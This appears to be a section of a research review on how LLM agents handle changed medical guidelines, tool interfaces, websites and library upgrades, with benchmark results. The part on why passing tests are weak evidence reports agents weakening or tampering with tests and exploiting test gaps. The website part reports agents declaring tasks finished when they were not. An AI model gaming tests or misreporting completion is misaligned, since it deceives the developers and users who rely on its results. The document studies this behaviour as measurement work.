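In medicine, a model has nothing like an error message or an installed library to check while it writes its answer. A patient's outcome may take years to appear and can't show which guideline applied. The main substitute is finding and reading the current document.

AI systems can adapt well to a revised guideline without retraining if someone supplies the new document. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 on five hepatitis B cases in which the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines recommended different treatment. Within days of the 2024 guideline's release, GPT-4's advice agreed with it 51% of the time without the document and 91% of the time with it.

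Models gain less when they have to find the document themselves. Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5 with two sets of medical research tools. One raised its accuracy on current guidelines from 79.7% to 85.3%, and the other lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure, an agent found the right guideline on a digestive tract tumour but gave the wrong answer about follow-up after treatment. Guan and colleagues blame conflicting search results, but their record of the agent's steps suggests the simpler explanation that it lacked the guideline's full text. It retrieved only the abstract, which doesn't mention follow-up, and some short search excerpts.

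Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues reported a similar result in November 2026, in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*. They tested Google's Gemini models on 630 patient cases based on guidance that the medical reference *BMJ Best Practice* had revised since December 2025. Web search improved agreement with the new guidance by 4.6 points, but the models did far better when given the guidance itself. Condensed extracts worked better than full reference pages in the main tests. Most of the team work at Google, and a Gemini model graded the answers.

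Evidence on today's leading models is limited. Nobody seems to have tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on a mix of old and current guidelines, or on retracted papers with web search turned on. The high error rates in this section come mostly from small or older models and could be well out of date.

A better model would still depend on what experts have published. *Position* (2026) points out that professional bodies rarely update guidelines, because each revision is a formal process involving many experts. Even the newest guideline can therefore lag behind the research, and a model that follows it will then repeat advice that newer studies contradict.

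## Calling tools whose interfaces have changed

Coding agents write many library calls from memory, but they don't have to remember how their own tools work. The program that runs the model puts a description of each tool in the context, along with a schema that lists the tool's parameters and their types. The model chooses a tool and writes a structured call, usually in JSON. The program then passes the call to the tool and adds the result to the context.

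Suppose an agent has a tool for finding train tickets, and a correct call looks like this:

```json
{"tool": "get-tickets",
 "arguments": {"fromStation": "Beijing", "toStation": "Shanghai", "date": "2026-12-09"}}
```

If the tool's developers rename `fromStation` to `origin`, the correct call becomes:

```json
{"tool": "get-tickets",
 "arguments": {"origin": "Beijing", "toStation": "Shanghai", "date": "2026-12-09"}}
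```

The new name is in the schema, so the model only has to copy it. This should be easier than handling the removal of `np.trapz`, where the model has to remember the replacement or look it up. The model can still make mistakes if other text in its context uses the old name, if a new tool resembles the right one, or if the tool starts returning something different.

### Repairing a call after a change

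Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested three kinds of interface drift:

- Descriptions: they added promotional wording or old examples with former parameter names. In the train example, the description might still contain a sample call with `fromStation`.
- Schemas: they renamed or reordered parameters.
- Tool lists: they added distractors, which are tools whose descriptions overlap with that of the right one.

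The original tools did the same thing throughout. The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. It had to write the correct call for 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, where the details come from a conversation among several people, and 200 from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

They also built a repair method, SchemaShield-Lite, which works without retraining:

1. The model writes a call as usual.
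2. A validator, which is an ordinary program, checks the tool's name, the required parameters and the structure of the arguments. If it finds no error, the call stands.
3. If the model didn't name a tool, the system asks it to try again with one of the visible tools.
4. The model gets one chance to repair the call. The prompt contains the task, the tool's current parameters, the faulty call and the errors, such as a missing `origin`.

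When the interfaces had changed, this raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on the DICE-BENCH tasks and from 58.0% to 80.5% on the BFCL tasks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared it with two simpler ways to make a second attempt. The percentages below come from separate runs, so they differ slightly from the main results.

| Second attempt | DICE-BENCH | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 59.0 |
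| Same prompt again | 72.7 | 61.0 |
| Told that the call was invalid and given the tool names | 75.3 | 62.5 |
| Full repair | 81.3 | 79.5 |

Repeating the prompt was unlikely to help, because the model was set to vary its answers as little as possible. The third row is a better comparison, and it suggests that the specific error messages mattered.

The repair didn't break any call that was already correct. This is to be expected, since the method changes only calls that fail validation, and a correct call should pass. Of the 45 BFCL tasks that the repair fixed, the model had failed 12 even with the original interface, so some of the improvement had nothing to do with drift.

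The extra prompts increased token use by 32.6% on DICE-BENCH and 47.1% on BFCL. In a later BFCL run, repair added about 3.5 seconds per task on average.

Preventing the errors may take less effort than repairing them. In a separate BFCL test, putting a short, uniform summary of the tool's current parameters in the first prompt raised accuracy from 64.0% to 81.0% without any repair. The repair step in this group of tests was told which tool was correct, so the result may not fully carry over to ordinary use.

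### Which kind of drift did most harm

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested each kind of change separately on DICE-BENCH. Changed descriptions lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, changed schemas by 0.7 and an added distractor by 4.7. Out of 300 tasks, these drops amount to about 4, 2 and 14 tasks, so only the distractor's effect is clearly a concern.

The distractor probably had such a large effect because each of these tasks originally came with only one tool, so the model didn't have to choose between tools until a second was added. One more tool might make little difference to an agent that already has 50. But long tool lists do make tasks harder. In *DynamicMCPBench*, by Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), models' success rates were 16 to 23 percentage points lower when the tools they needed were mixed into a catalogue of 1,168.

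Repair helped some models more than others. A larger Qwen model improved from 63.5% to 84.5% on BFCL, but Llama 4 Scout improved only from 63.5% to 66.5%, because it often failed to name a tool even when asked again. GPT-4o mini, an older closed model, fell only from 86.5% to 84.0% after the changes and recovered to 86.0% with repair, a gain that could be due to chance. Repair may therefore be of little use to stronger models when the changes are small.

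Chattopadhyay and colleagues invented the changes in their experiment. To check whether these were realistic, they compared them with 11 changelog entries from Notion and Stripe, two companies with widely used web APIs. Six entries matched the invented changes to descriptions or schemas, and three resembled additions to a tool list. The other two were larger restructurings, which the experiment didn't cover.

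The validator also checks only the form of a call. In 22 of the 85 DICE-BENCH tasks that the model failed after the changes, the call was valid but had the wrong content. A validator also can't detect a change in a tool's behaviour if the interface stays the same. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Accepted but Wrong* for code moved to a newer version.

### When a server's tools change

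Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, and these can change or disappear without any action by the user. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,869 code projects with remotely hosted servers every week for three months, during which the share of working servers fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. It also compared published versions of 515 servers and found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

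Old versions of servers are often impossible to run, so Liu and colleagues created new ones. They had Claude Opus 4.5 modify the code of 123 working servers over five rounds, for example by adding tools, merging them or rewriting their descriptions. The model was supposed to keep the original functions working. Agents then attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and with the versions from the third and fifth rounds. Another model scored how well the agents completed each task, from 1 to 10.

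| Model | Original | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 lost about 14% of their original scores, while Opus 4.6 lost only 5%. All three had nearly the same original scores, so a test on unchanged tools wouldn't have revealed the difference.

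Most of the drop in scores came from added tools (0.96 points), merged tools (0.90) and rewritten tool descriptions (0.81). Removing tools or parameters had almost no effect. These results agree with Chattopadhyay and colleagues' result for distractors but not their result for descriptions. The size of the edits may explain the difference, since new descriptions in MCPEvol-Bench could change how an agent planned the whole task.

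The train-ticket tool, one of the real tools in the benchmark, shows how this can happen. An agent asked to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai searched by city name when given the original description, and found all the trains. The new description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent then used that tool and searched for trains between just two stations, and its score fell from perfect to 5. Searching by city name was still allowed, so the agent did worse because it followed a suggestion in the current documentation.

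The three strongest models made about a third more planning and reasoning errors after the changes, but they didn't choose the wrong tool or write invalid calls significantly more often. This fits the idea that models can copy parameter names from a visible schema but have more trouble deciding how to use a changed set of tools.

Liu and colleagues interpret the falling scores as a failure to adapt, but the agents started each task with only the current tool list and had no notes from earlier versions. The scores may instead have fallen because the new versions were harder to use. The tasks may also have suited the original servers better, because Liu and colleagues wrote them for those servers and kept only the tasks that seemed solvable.

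A smaller test with real old server versions supports the second explanation. On 86 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current servers and 6.63 with older ones. The older tools gave worse results, the opposite of the main experiment, but in both tests scores fell when the server differed from the one in the benchmark's original collection.

Letting the agent plan, review its work or keep a memory recovered some of the loss. With memory, GPT-5.4's score on the fifth-round servers rose from 6.24 to 6.71, compared with 7.23 on the original servers.

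### Servers that return different answers

A server can keep the same tools and still return different results. Kamiński and colleagues repeated 246 recorded sequences of tool calls on live servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% gave the same result as before, 67% gave a different one, and 0.4% failed because of a changed schema or missing data.

Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons. If all of these failures were permanent, about 26% of calls would have been broken, which is closer to the loss of servers that Liu and colleagues observed. The 0.4% figure therefore probably understates how often tools stop working.

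A different result may still be correct, since a search for new papers should return different papers each month. Results from servers for software developers were the same 90% of the time, compared with 19% to 25% for searches of scholarly and government sources. But an agent's saved answer may now be outdated, and the tool will not produce an error to reveal this.

The best of 24 models in DynamicMCPBench, Qwen3.7 Max, solved 51.2% of the tasks in all three attempts. Because the benchmark replays recorded results so that every model gets the same answers, this score doesn't measure how well models cope with a changing server.

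### Wrong results that look right

Agents are much better at noticing an error message than a plausible wrong result. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models 24 tasks in simulated systems, such as travel booking and share trading, and introduced one fault into the tool calls in most of the 1,920 runs. Some faults produced an error message, while others let the call succeed but changed the result, for example by raising or lowering a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

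A second model judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan also checked whether each run left the simulated system in the same state as a run without a fault.

| Fault | Agent treated it as a problem (%) | Same end state (%) | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6 | 59.6 | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2 | 39.9 | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2 | 59.2 | 1.9 |
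| Plausible wrong value | 58.8 | 60.4 | 0.6 |

In the first row, which is the baseline for the others, agents reported a problem in 26.8% of cases even though the call had worked, so some of the apparent detections of wrong values were probably false alarms. Two runs without a fault ended in the same state just 63.3% of the time, so the missing tool was the only fault that clearly affected the outcome.

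The wrong values look harmless in the third column partly because of how Kraishan measured success. An agent that reads a wrong share price and reports it to the user leaves the trading system unchanged, so the run counts as a success even though the user has the wrong price.

No agent could have noticed every wrong value. A fuel reading that exceeds the size of the tank is clearly wrong, but a share price that is 30% too high may look normal to an agent that has never seen the right one. The 58.8% therefore understates how well agents use the evidence they have. It may also exclude cases where an agent noticed a problem but didn't mention it.

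Kraishan compared three models that reason before answering with similar models that don't, and found that the two groups recovered from faults about equally often. The reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults but changed their next action more often. In a test with two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, instructing the models to check every tool result barely changed how often they detected wrong values (59.6% with the instruction and 60.6% without it).

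All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and the reasoning models were limited in how much they could think, so current models may notice more. A program that checks values as they arrive, for example by rejecting a fuel reading above the tank's capacity, would help with any model, but someone has to know which limits to check.

### Redesigned websites and screens

Some agents operate websites and applications through the same interface people use, clicking buttons and filling in forms. They have no schema that would show when a button has moved. Some read the page's underlying text and structure, while others work only from screenshots.

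In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) recreated three kinds of website (an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop) in six designs from different periods of the web. The content and the 231 goals stayed the same across designs. In one old design, the search box is at the bottom of the page, while newer designs may use a search icon or show pop-up advertisements.

Ishmam and Marino found that open models working from screenshots were vulnerable to redesigns. Models that read the page's text did better at first but became brittle after fine-tuning on a single design. Training on several designs raised the success rate of a small Qwen model from 20.4% to 37.7%, but this requires retraining. Older designs can be easier for agents that read text, even if people find them awkward, because their structure is often simpler.

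*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on a wider range of changes. The researchers ran 519 tasks on seven websites, each once normally and once with a change that a competent user could work around. Some changes affected the layout, for example by hiding a button or putting a label next to the wrong field. Others introduced slow responses, temporary errors or false success messages. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

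| Who did the task | Normal site | Changed site |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3 | 35.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5 | 31.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, screenshots only | 33.7 | 15.8 |
| People, first attempt | 76.4 | 66.4 |
| People, second attempt | 80.7 | 75.0 |

People attempted only 140 of the tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the models' scores. The drops are more informative. People's first-attempt scores fell by 10.0 percentage points, while the scores of the six models that read the page's text fell by an average of 22.9 points.

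Those models also failed about half of the tasks they had completed on the normal site. Some of these failures would have happened even if the site had not changed, since Kraishan's results show how much agents can vary between identical runs.

Changes that hid or blocked the usual control lowered the six models' scores by only about 7 points on average, although the models were already worse at those tasks on the normal sites. Changes that required the models to check the result of an action lowered their scores by about 33 points. In 75% of their failures, the model declared the task finished even though a required change was missing.

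False success messages were a major cause of failure. In these tasks, the website reported that it had saved a change, but nothing had changed on the server. The six models failed 70% of these runs. Reloading the page would have exposed the problem, so an agent needs to check the saved data instead of relying on the message. Kraishan similarly found that agents using tools responded to error messages much more reliably than to wrong content.

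Effects were also large in other benchmarks. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), disturbances in the interface reduced the success rates of desktop and web agents by 13.8% to 42.9% of their original values. In *StressWeb* (2026), agents performed an identical action twice in a row in 58.4% of runs on normal pages and about 96% of runs in the two "Remap" settings. They apparently kept trying an action that no longer did what they expected.

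It's hard to tell from such results which part of a redesign causes the problem. *WebPageBench* (2026) helps isolate the cause by keeping the task the same and changing one control at a time, for instance replacing a pop-up calendar with a plain date field. Of its 87 task variants, 82 differ from the original in exactly one control.

Nobody seems to have published results on these website tests for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so today's best agents may well do better.

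### When an agent's notes about a tool go out of date

Agents can save what they learn about a tool and use it in later sessions. A note might record that `get-tickets` needs `fromStation`, or contain a short program, called a wrapper, that calls the tool. If the parameter's name later changes, the note leaves the agent with outdated knowledge again, even though the tool's current description is in the agent's context.

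In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' experiment, adding old examples and promotional wording to descriptions lowered the score by only 1.3 points. This is a little evidence that the model usually followed the schema, as it seems to have done here. But an agent might give more weight to its own note, particularly if the note records that the method worked last time.

A wrapper is riskier because the agent may run it without reading the current schema. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) warns that stored wrappers can fail silently when a remote API changes its addresses or parameter types. It recommends updating the wrappers automatically from the current schema or checking their assumptions each time they run.

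Many systems do neither. *SoK* (2026), another survey of agent skills, reports that active detection of such changes is largely absent. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) gives two examples of systems that store skills as code. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, has no step for removing old skills, and ASPIRE, a system for robots, checks a skill only when first adding it to the library.

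Outdated notes can also lead to further mistakes. Du (2026) notes in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that an agent's memory affects what it does, which in turn affects what it stores next. One wrong entry can therefore influence many later steps.

*Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (2024) describes one way to correct outdated tool descriptions. After the model successfully calls a changed tool, it writes a new description based on what happened and adds it to its prompt for later calls. The system also trains the model, but rewriting the description doesn't change any weights.

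This method depends on the agent recognising when a call has succeeded. If a call returns a plausible wrong value, the agent could save the faulty call as the new correct one. As a separate check, each note could include a copy of the tool's schema, so that a program could flag the note whenever the schema changes. This would catch the renaming of `fromStation` but miss a tool that kept its schema and started returning prices in a different currency.

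## Upgrading existing code and checking the result

A remote server or a website can change without warning, but developers usually choose when to upgrade a library. This gives them a chance to check the program before users get the new version. Changing `numpy==1.26.4` to `numpy==2.4.0` in a project's list of requirements takes a few seconds. Most of the work is in finding and fixing code that relied on the old version:

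1. Read the release notes for every version between the old one and the new one. For this upgrade, they cover the removal of `np.trapz` and the new result type of `np.float32(3) + 3.`
2. Search the project for code that the changes affect, including code that reaches a function through a different name or a helper function.
3. Edit that code and leave the rest alone.
4. Install the new version, confirm that it is the one requested, and build the program.
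5. Run the project's tests.
6. Run the old program on the old version and the edited program on the new one with the same inputs, and explain every difference.

Building and testing the code will usually reveal a call to `np.trapz`. The new result type may show up only in the final comparison, and only if one of the inputs triggers it.

Comparing versions can also show where a problem started. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) describes BBCFixer, which runs a failing test under the old and new versions of a library and looks for calls that return different values. On 100 silent changes in Python and JavaScript libraries, its average pass rate was up to 17% higher than an ordinary agent's. It needs a failing test, so it can't help with a change that no test detects.

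### Two systems from 2025

*MIGRATELIB* (Islam, Jha and colleagues, 2025) automates the related job of replacing one Python library with a similar one. The tool finds the files that use the old library, has GPT-4o rewrite them, and compares test results from before and after. If a test that used to pass now fails, the tool looks for two common mistakes, one of which is code that the model left out, and corrects any it finds.

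Islam and colleagues used GPT-4o to try 717 library replacements in 175 projects, which they chose because the projects' tests ran more than 80% of the code. In 32% of cases, every test that had passed before still passed, with no manual work. They then tried to finish 43 of the other 484 by hand and succeeded with 24, making only 27% of the changes in those themselves. GPT-4o probably knew most of these libraries from training, so the study is a better test of editing than of adapting to new releases.

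In *LLM Agents for Automated Dependency Upgrades* (2025), Tawosi, Alamir and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan tested a system of LLM agents on upgrades of a Java framework. One agent reads short summaries of the code, along with a migration guide if there is one, and decides what to change. A second agent makes the edits. The system then builds and tests the project and sends any errors back to the first agent. If the same error keeps returning, the system stops and hands the work to a person.

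The team wrote three small projects and upgraded each by hand for comparison. The table shows how many lines each system removed, and how many of those the developers had also removed.

| Upgrade | Removed by developers | GPT-4o system | Matching | OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 to 3.2 | 62 | 67 | 48 | 78 | 45 |
| 3.2 to 3.3 | 37 | 7 | 5 | 128 | 22 |
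| 3.3 to 3.4 | 31 | 9 | 5 | 132 | 9 |

The paper's summary gives a precision of 71.4%, which comes from the second upgrade, where 5 of the 7 lines the system removed matched the developers' removals. But the developers removed 37 lines in that upgrade, so the system made only 14% of the necessary removals. Both systems did best on the first upgrade, which had the most complete migration guide. Each upgrade was tested on only one project, so this is weak evidence that the guide helped.

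### Real upgrades with hidden tests

Bots such as Dependabot automatically propose new version numbers for a project's libraries. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, collected 203 cases where the new number wasn't enough and a developer also had to edit the code. Their benchmark, DepBench, covers five groups of packages, including those for JavaScript, Java and Python. They kept a case only if it gave the right result in four situations:

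| Library version | Code | Tests | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Original | Original | Pass |
| New | Original | Hidden | Fail |
| New | Developers' fix | Hidden | Pass |
| Old | Developers' fix | Hidden | Fail |

The second row confirms that the upgrade causes a problem, and the last row rules out a fix that would pass without the upgrade. Each agent was given the original project, told to upgrade, and allowed up to an hour. It could read documentation but not the page with the developers' fix. The next table shows, for each model and agent program, the percentage of upgrades that passed the hidden tests.

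| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.5 | 48.8 | 49.3 | 39.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.4 | | 43.3 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.1 | | 28.1 | 26.1 |

Sixty-five of the 203 tasks went unsolved by every combination. These tasks are harder than ordinary upgrades because Luo and colleagues excluded every case where changing the version number was enough. The models are also older than today's leading ones.

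Agents relied more on the installed library and on test results than on documentation. With GPT-5.5, Copilot CLI consulted documentation or release notes in 18 of its 203 runs and Codex did so in 97, yet they solved almost the same number of tasks. Release notes could still be useful, since an agent may open them only when it is already having trouble.

The most common problem in the failed runs was an incomplete migration (36.5%), followed by wrong behaviour after the upgrade (31.5%) and a wrong diagnosis (28.6%). A run could have more than one of these problems. Language models labelled the problems and often disagreed, so the percentages are rough.

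Two of the failures raise doubts about what counts as correct. In one task, a library for the code-hosting service GitLab had changed its identifiers from the type `int` to `int64`. Two agents updated part of the project but converted the identifiers back to `int` in a helper function. Both failed because the hidden tests required `int64` throughout. However, the library's migration guide explicitly allows converting back to `int`, so the agents failed partly because the project's developers had chosen to keep `int64`.

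The other task was to upgrade TinkerPop, a library for querying connected data. In the new version, adding 1 to the largest 64-bit whole number causes an overflow error, as documented in the upgrade guide. Two agents added code to preserve the old behaviour, but the hidden test required the error. An upgrade should often preserve old behaviour, and the instruction didn't specify whether to keep it here. The scores may therefore understate how often agents produced a reasonable upgrade.

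Luo and colleagues also wrote a skill containing a procedure much like the first five steps above. It raised the pass rate from 49.3% to 56.7% with Copilot CLI and from 48.8% to 51.7% with Codex. The second gain is only six tasks and could be due to chance, as could some of the first.

### Migrations across thousands of projects

*Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two large migrations at the financial data company. One moved C++ projects to a different build system, and the other changed how the company packages Python programs. Both required finding, editing and checking affected code, though neither was a simple library upgrade.

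For C++, Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted information from the old build file, and the system used fixed templates to turn it into a new one. The system then built the project and ran its tests before proposing the change to the team that owned the project. For Python, a model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the changes directly. The system checked the packaging and made sure that command-line programs could still display their help text, but it didn't run the project's tests.

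These weaker checks could miss a serious mistake. For example, Python code that imports `PIL` needs a package called `pillow`, and a program with the wrong package could pass the checks and fail only after the team deployed it. The table shows what had happened to the proposed changes at least two months later.

| Outcome | C++ | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 2,039 | 294 |
| Accepted | 34.2% | 10.5% |
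| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the checks, because a team can accept a tested change with less work and risk. That is plausible, but the C++ projects were also more alike, their migration started earlier, and an engineer helped with the reviews.

Whether a team accepts a change is not a reliable measure of whether the change is correct or useful. Of the 51 Python projects that rejected a change, 34 later completed the migration themselves, and 14 of those reused most of the proposed code. The most common outcome was no decision, so writing changes faster wouldn't have helped much. As models improved, Corchero and colleagues gave them more of the editing but still used ordinary programs for all the checking.

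Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* estimates that agents saved one team ten weeks of engineering work in moving thousands of users of its datasets to new versions. But according to Luo and colleagues, Spotify reported in September 2026 that an automated library upgrade had passed its safety checks and then failed after deployment, affecting users.

### Why passing tests are weak evidence

Tests can pass after an upgrade even if the program no longer works, because they may not cover the behaviour that changed. An agent may also weaken the tests, or run a command that finds none, as in the pyflow case. Labels in the DepBench study indicate tampering in 71 of the 1,262 failed runs. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026), which tests upgrades of Python projects, found solutions that exploited gaps in the tests.

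Measuring how much of the code the tests run can expose some cases where an agent gamed the migration. *FreshBrew* (2025), a benchmark for moving projects from Java 8 to later versions, treats a drop of more than 5% in this coverage as a sign of gaming. This check wouldn't catch an honest mistake in a case the tests never covered.

In *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) show that even a large test suite can mislead. They asked agents to move 20 projects to another language, framework, platform or build system without changing what the software does. They recorded the original software's behaviour in 130,118 checks, an average of more than 6,000 per project. The unchanged originals pass every check, so a perfect score doesn't show that an agent did any of the work.

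Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, made 520 attempts in total:

- 118 attempts passed every check.
- 30 of those had not completed the required migration, leaving 88.
- Six other agents then spent up to an hour each looking for differences between each of the 88 programs and the original. They found at least one in 60 of them.

Only 28 of the 118 attempts with perfect test scores met the full standard. In one of the 60, a new version of a data-file reader no longer recognised timestamps with a comma as the decimal mark. The original accepted them through a feature of Go's standard library, and none of the recorded checks covered this.

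Under this standard, one small difference is enough for rejection. Rewriting a whole project also creates more chances for error than upgrading one library. A library upgrade has the further advantage that its release notes list what changed, so developers know which inputs to test.

### Testing the documented change

Chen and colleagues measured how much difference such inputs make. They wrote 73 small tasks about documented changes between CPython 3.9 and 3.12 (the standard implementation of Python), between Node.js 20 and 24, and between SQLite 3.51 and 3.54 (a database program). In 34 tasks the change is loud, in 25 it is silent, and in 7 no available repair is correct. The remaining 7 are controls, where the change doesn't affect the program.

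Each task includes an old program, a requirement it must keep meeting, and a list of code fragments that could replace parts of it. Because the list is finite, Chen and colleagues could run every possible repair instead of only those a model chose.

A repair is correct if it satisfies a hidden contract. On inputs the model never sees, the repaired program's output must meet the requirement and, wherever the requirement covers that output, match what the old program produced on the old version. The repaired program must also leave behind the same files as the old one.

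The release check ran each repair on a few visible inputs, without access to the hidden ones, and accepted it if the output met the requirement. When it used only typical inputs, it accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs for the 52 affected tasks in the main test. In 18 of those tasks, it would have accepted the old program unchanged.

Chen and colleagues then used the release note to write and add one edge input per task, meant to trigger the documented change. This cut the share of wrong repairs that passed the check from 41.0% to 6.5% overall, and from 57.1% to 8.0% for silent changes. The check rejected 1.0% of correct repairs both with and without the edge input.

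### A silent change to `sum`

In one of the silent changes, Python's `sum` function now gives more accurate totals for numbers with decimals. The task involves a program whose totals must match those already stored in a ledger. Chen and colleagues share their test data only on request, to keep it out of model training, so the numbers here come from a separate example.

1. The release note says that `sum` has become more accurate. The change can therefore matter only where small rounding errors used to build up.
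2. A typical input might be 10.5, 20.25 and 4.0. The total is 34.75 in both versions, so the old program passes.
3. A suitable edge input is 0.1 repeated ten times, because a computer can't store 0.1 exactly.
4. Running the old program on Python 3.9 gives the expected total, 0.9999999999999999.
5. On Python 3.12, the same program returns 1.0, so the check fails.

```python
entries = [0.1] * 10

sum(entries)               # 3.9: 0.9999999999999999    3.12: 1.0
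round(sum(entries), 2)     # 1.0 in both versions, so this repair fails

total = 0.0
for entry in entries:
    total += entry         # ends at 0.9999999999999999 in both versions
```

Rounding the total gives 34.75 for the typical input but fails with the edge input, even though it looks like a sensible repair. Adding the entries one at a time restores the old result. In the study, the old program also passed with the typical input and failed with the edge input, and only one of the six programs to choose from was correct.

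The new total is more accurate, and is wrong here only because the program has to match old records. Another team might want 1.0, just as the developers in the TinkerPop task wanted the new overflow error. Running the old program shows what the old answer was, but somebody has to decide whether the upgraded program should still give it.

### Which results Chen and colleagues predicted

Chen and colleagues preregistered much of the study, fixing their hypotheses and criteria for success before running the relevant experiments. They also report descriptive results, which were not tested against such criteria. After the first stage, they enlarged the menu from 405 fragments to 1,491, then added 233 that were especially hard to reject. The table shows the percentage of wrong repairs accepted, averaged over tasks.

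| Added to the typical inputs | Menu | Before | After | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge input | First | 41.0 | 6.5 | Descriptive |
| Edge input, 15 new changes only | First | 47.1 | 6.1 | Preregistered, supported |
| Edge input | Larger | 27.8 | 4.5 | Preregistered, supported |
| Edge input | With hard cases | 33.7 | 5.8 | Preregistered, supported |
| GPT-5.6-luna's inputs | First | 41.0 | 7.0 | Descriptive |
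| GPT-5.6-luna's inputs | Larger | 27.8 | 5.3 | Preregistered, supported |
| GPT-5.6-luna's inputs | With hard cases | 33.7 | 5.8 | Preregistered, supported |
| Only inputs GPT-5.6-luna marked as still binding | First | 41.0 | 15.7 | Preregistered, not supported |
| qwen3.6's inputs | With hard cases | 33.7 | 9.4 | Preregistered, not supported |
| Qwen3-8B's inputs | With hard cases | 33.7 | 18.2 | Preregistered, not supported |

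The result for the 15 new changes is weaker evidence than its label suggests, because Chen and colleagues had already calculated it when they registered the test. They finalized the tests for the two later menus before building the menus, so those results are more convincing.

The starting percentage depends on the menu, so the 41.0% does not estimate how often wrong repairs pass in ordinary projects. On the larger menu, the percentage fell from 41.0% to 27.8% because most of the new wrong fragments failed even on typical inputs, but the number of wrong programs that passed typical inputs rose from 113 to 445.

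The contracts are another weak point. GPT-5.6-luna reviewed them and objected to 34 of the 73, most often because a check seemed stricter than the requirement. Removing the two most disputed checks didn't change any verdicts. Three people, including the first author, reviewed a sample of 40 contracts for strictness and upheld none of the model's 11 objections to them. But nobody outside the team has reviewed the contracts in full, and the study did not meet its own standard for strong evidence.

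### Test inputs from another model

Developers may not have time to write an edge input for every change, so Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost model from OpenAI, to write up to three inputs per task. They gave it the requirement, the release note, the output checks and a typical input with its old output, but not the program, the possible repairs or the hidden inputs. The old program supplied the expected outputs, so an arithmetic mistake by the model couldn't make the check wrong.

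These inputs worked nearly as well as the edge inputs. Three of them happened to match a hidden input, and without those three the first result in the table would be 9.0% instead of 7.0%.

Two smaller models were worse at producing these inputs. Inputs from qwen3.6 caught most wrong repairs but also raised the share of correct repairs rejected from 1.0% to 8.3%. One problem was a task whose expected output depended on a module that Python had removed, so no correct repair could reproduce that output. Qwen3-8B often failed to produce inputs in the required format.

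GPT-5.6-luna also had to mark, for each input, whether the old output was still required. Using only the inputs for which it marked the old output as required raised the share of wrong repairs accepted from 7.0% to 15.7%. The model tended to exclude the inputs that revealed the change. This is a reason to have a person decide which old outputs are still required, even if a model writes the inputs.

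### A model's own tests

Coding agents usually test their own work. In another part of the study, four models repaired the programs by choosing from the first menu. If a repair failed the check, the model could revise it once. The table shows how many of 456 attempts ended with a wrong repair that passed the check.

| Model | No check | Typical inputs | Typical and own inputs | Typical and edge inputs |
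|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 45 | 22 | 9 | 7 |
| qwen3.6 | 97 | 49 | 30 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 111 | 71 | 47 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 182 | 98 | 80 | 24 |

The models could see the extra inputs while they worked, so some of the improvement may come from better repairs and not only from a better check. When gpt-oss-20b had the edge input as well as typical inputs, the number of correct repairs accepted rose from 320 to 353, and the share of accepted repairs that were wrong fell from 18% to 2%.

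Preregistered tests supported the effect of the edge input for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The results for the other two models are descriptive. The models' own inputs reduced wrong repairs in every case, but none of the reductions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

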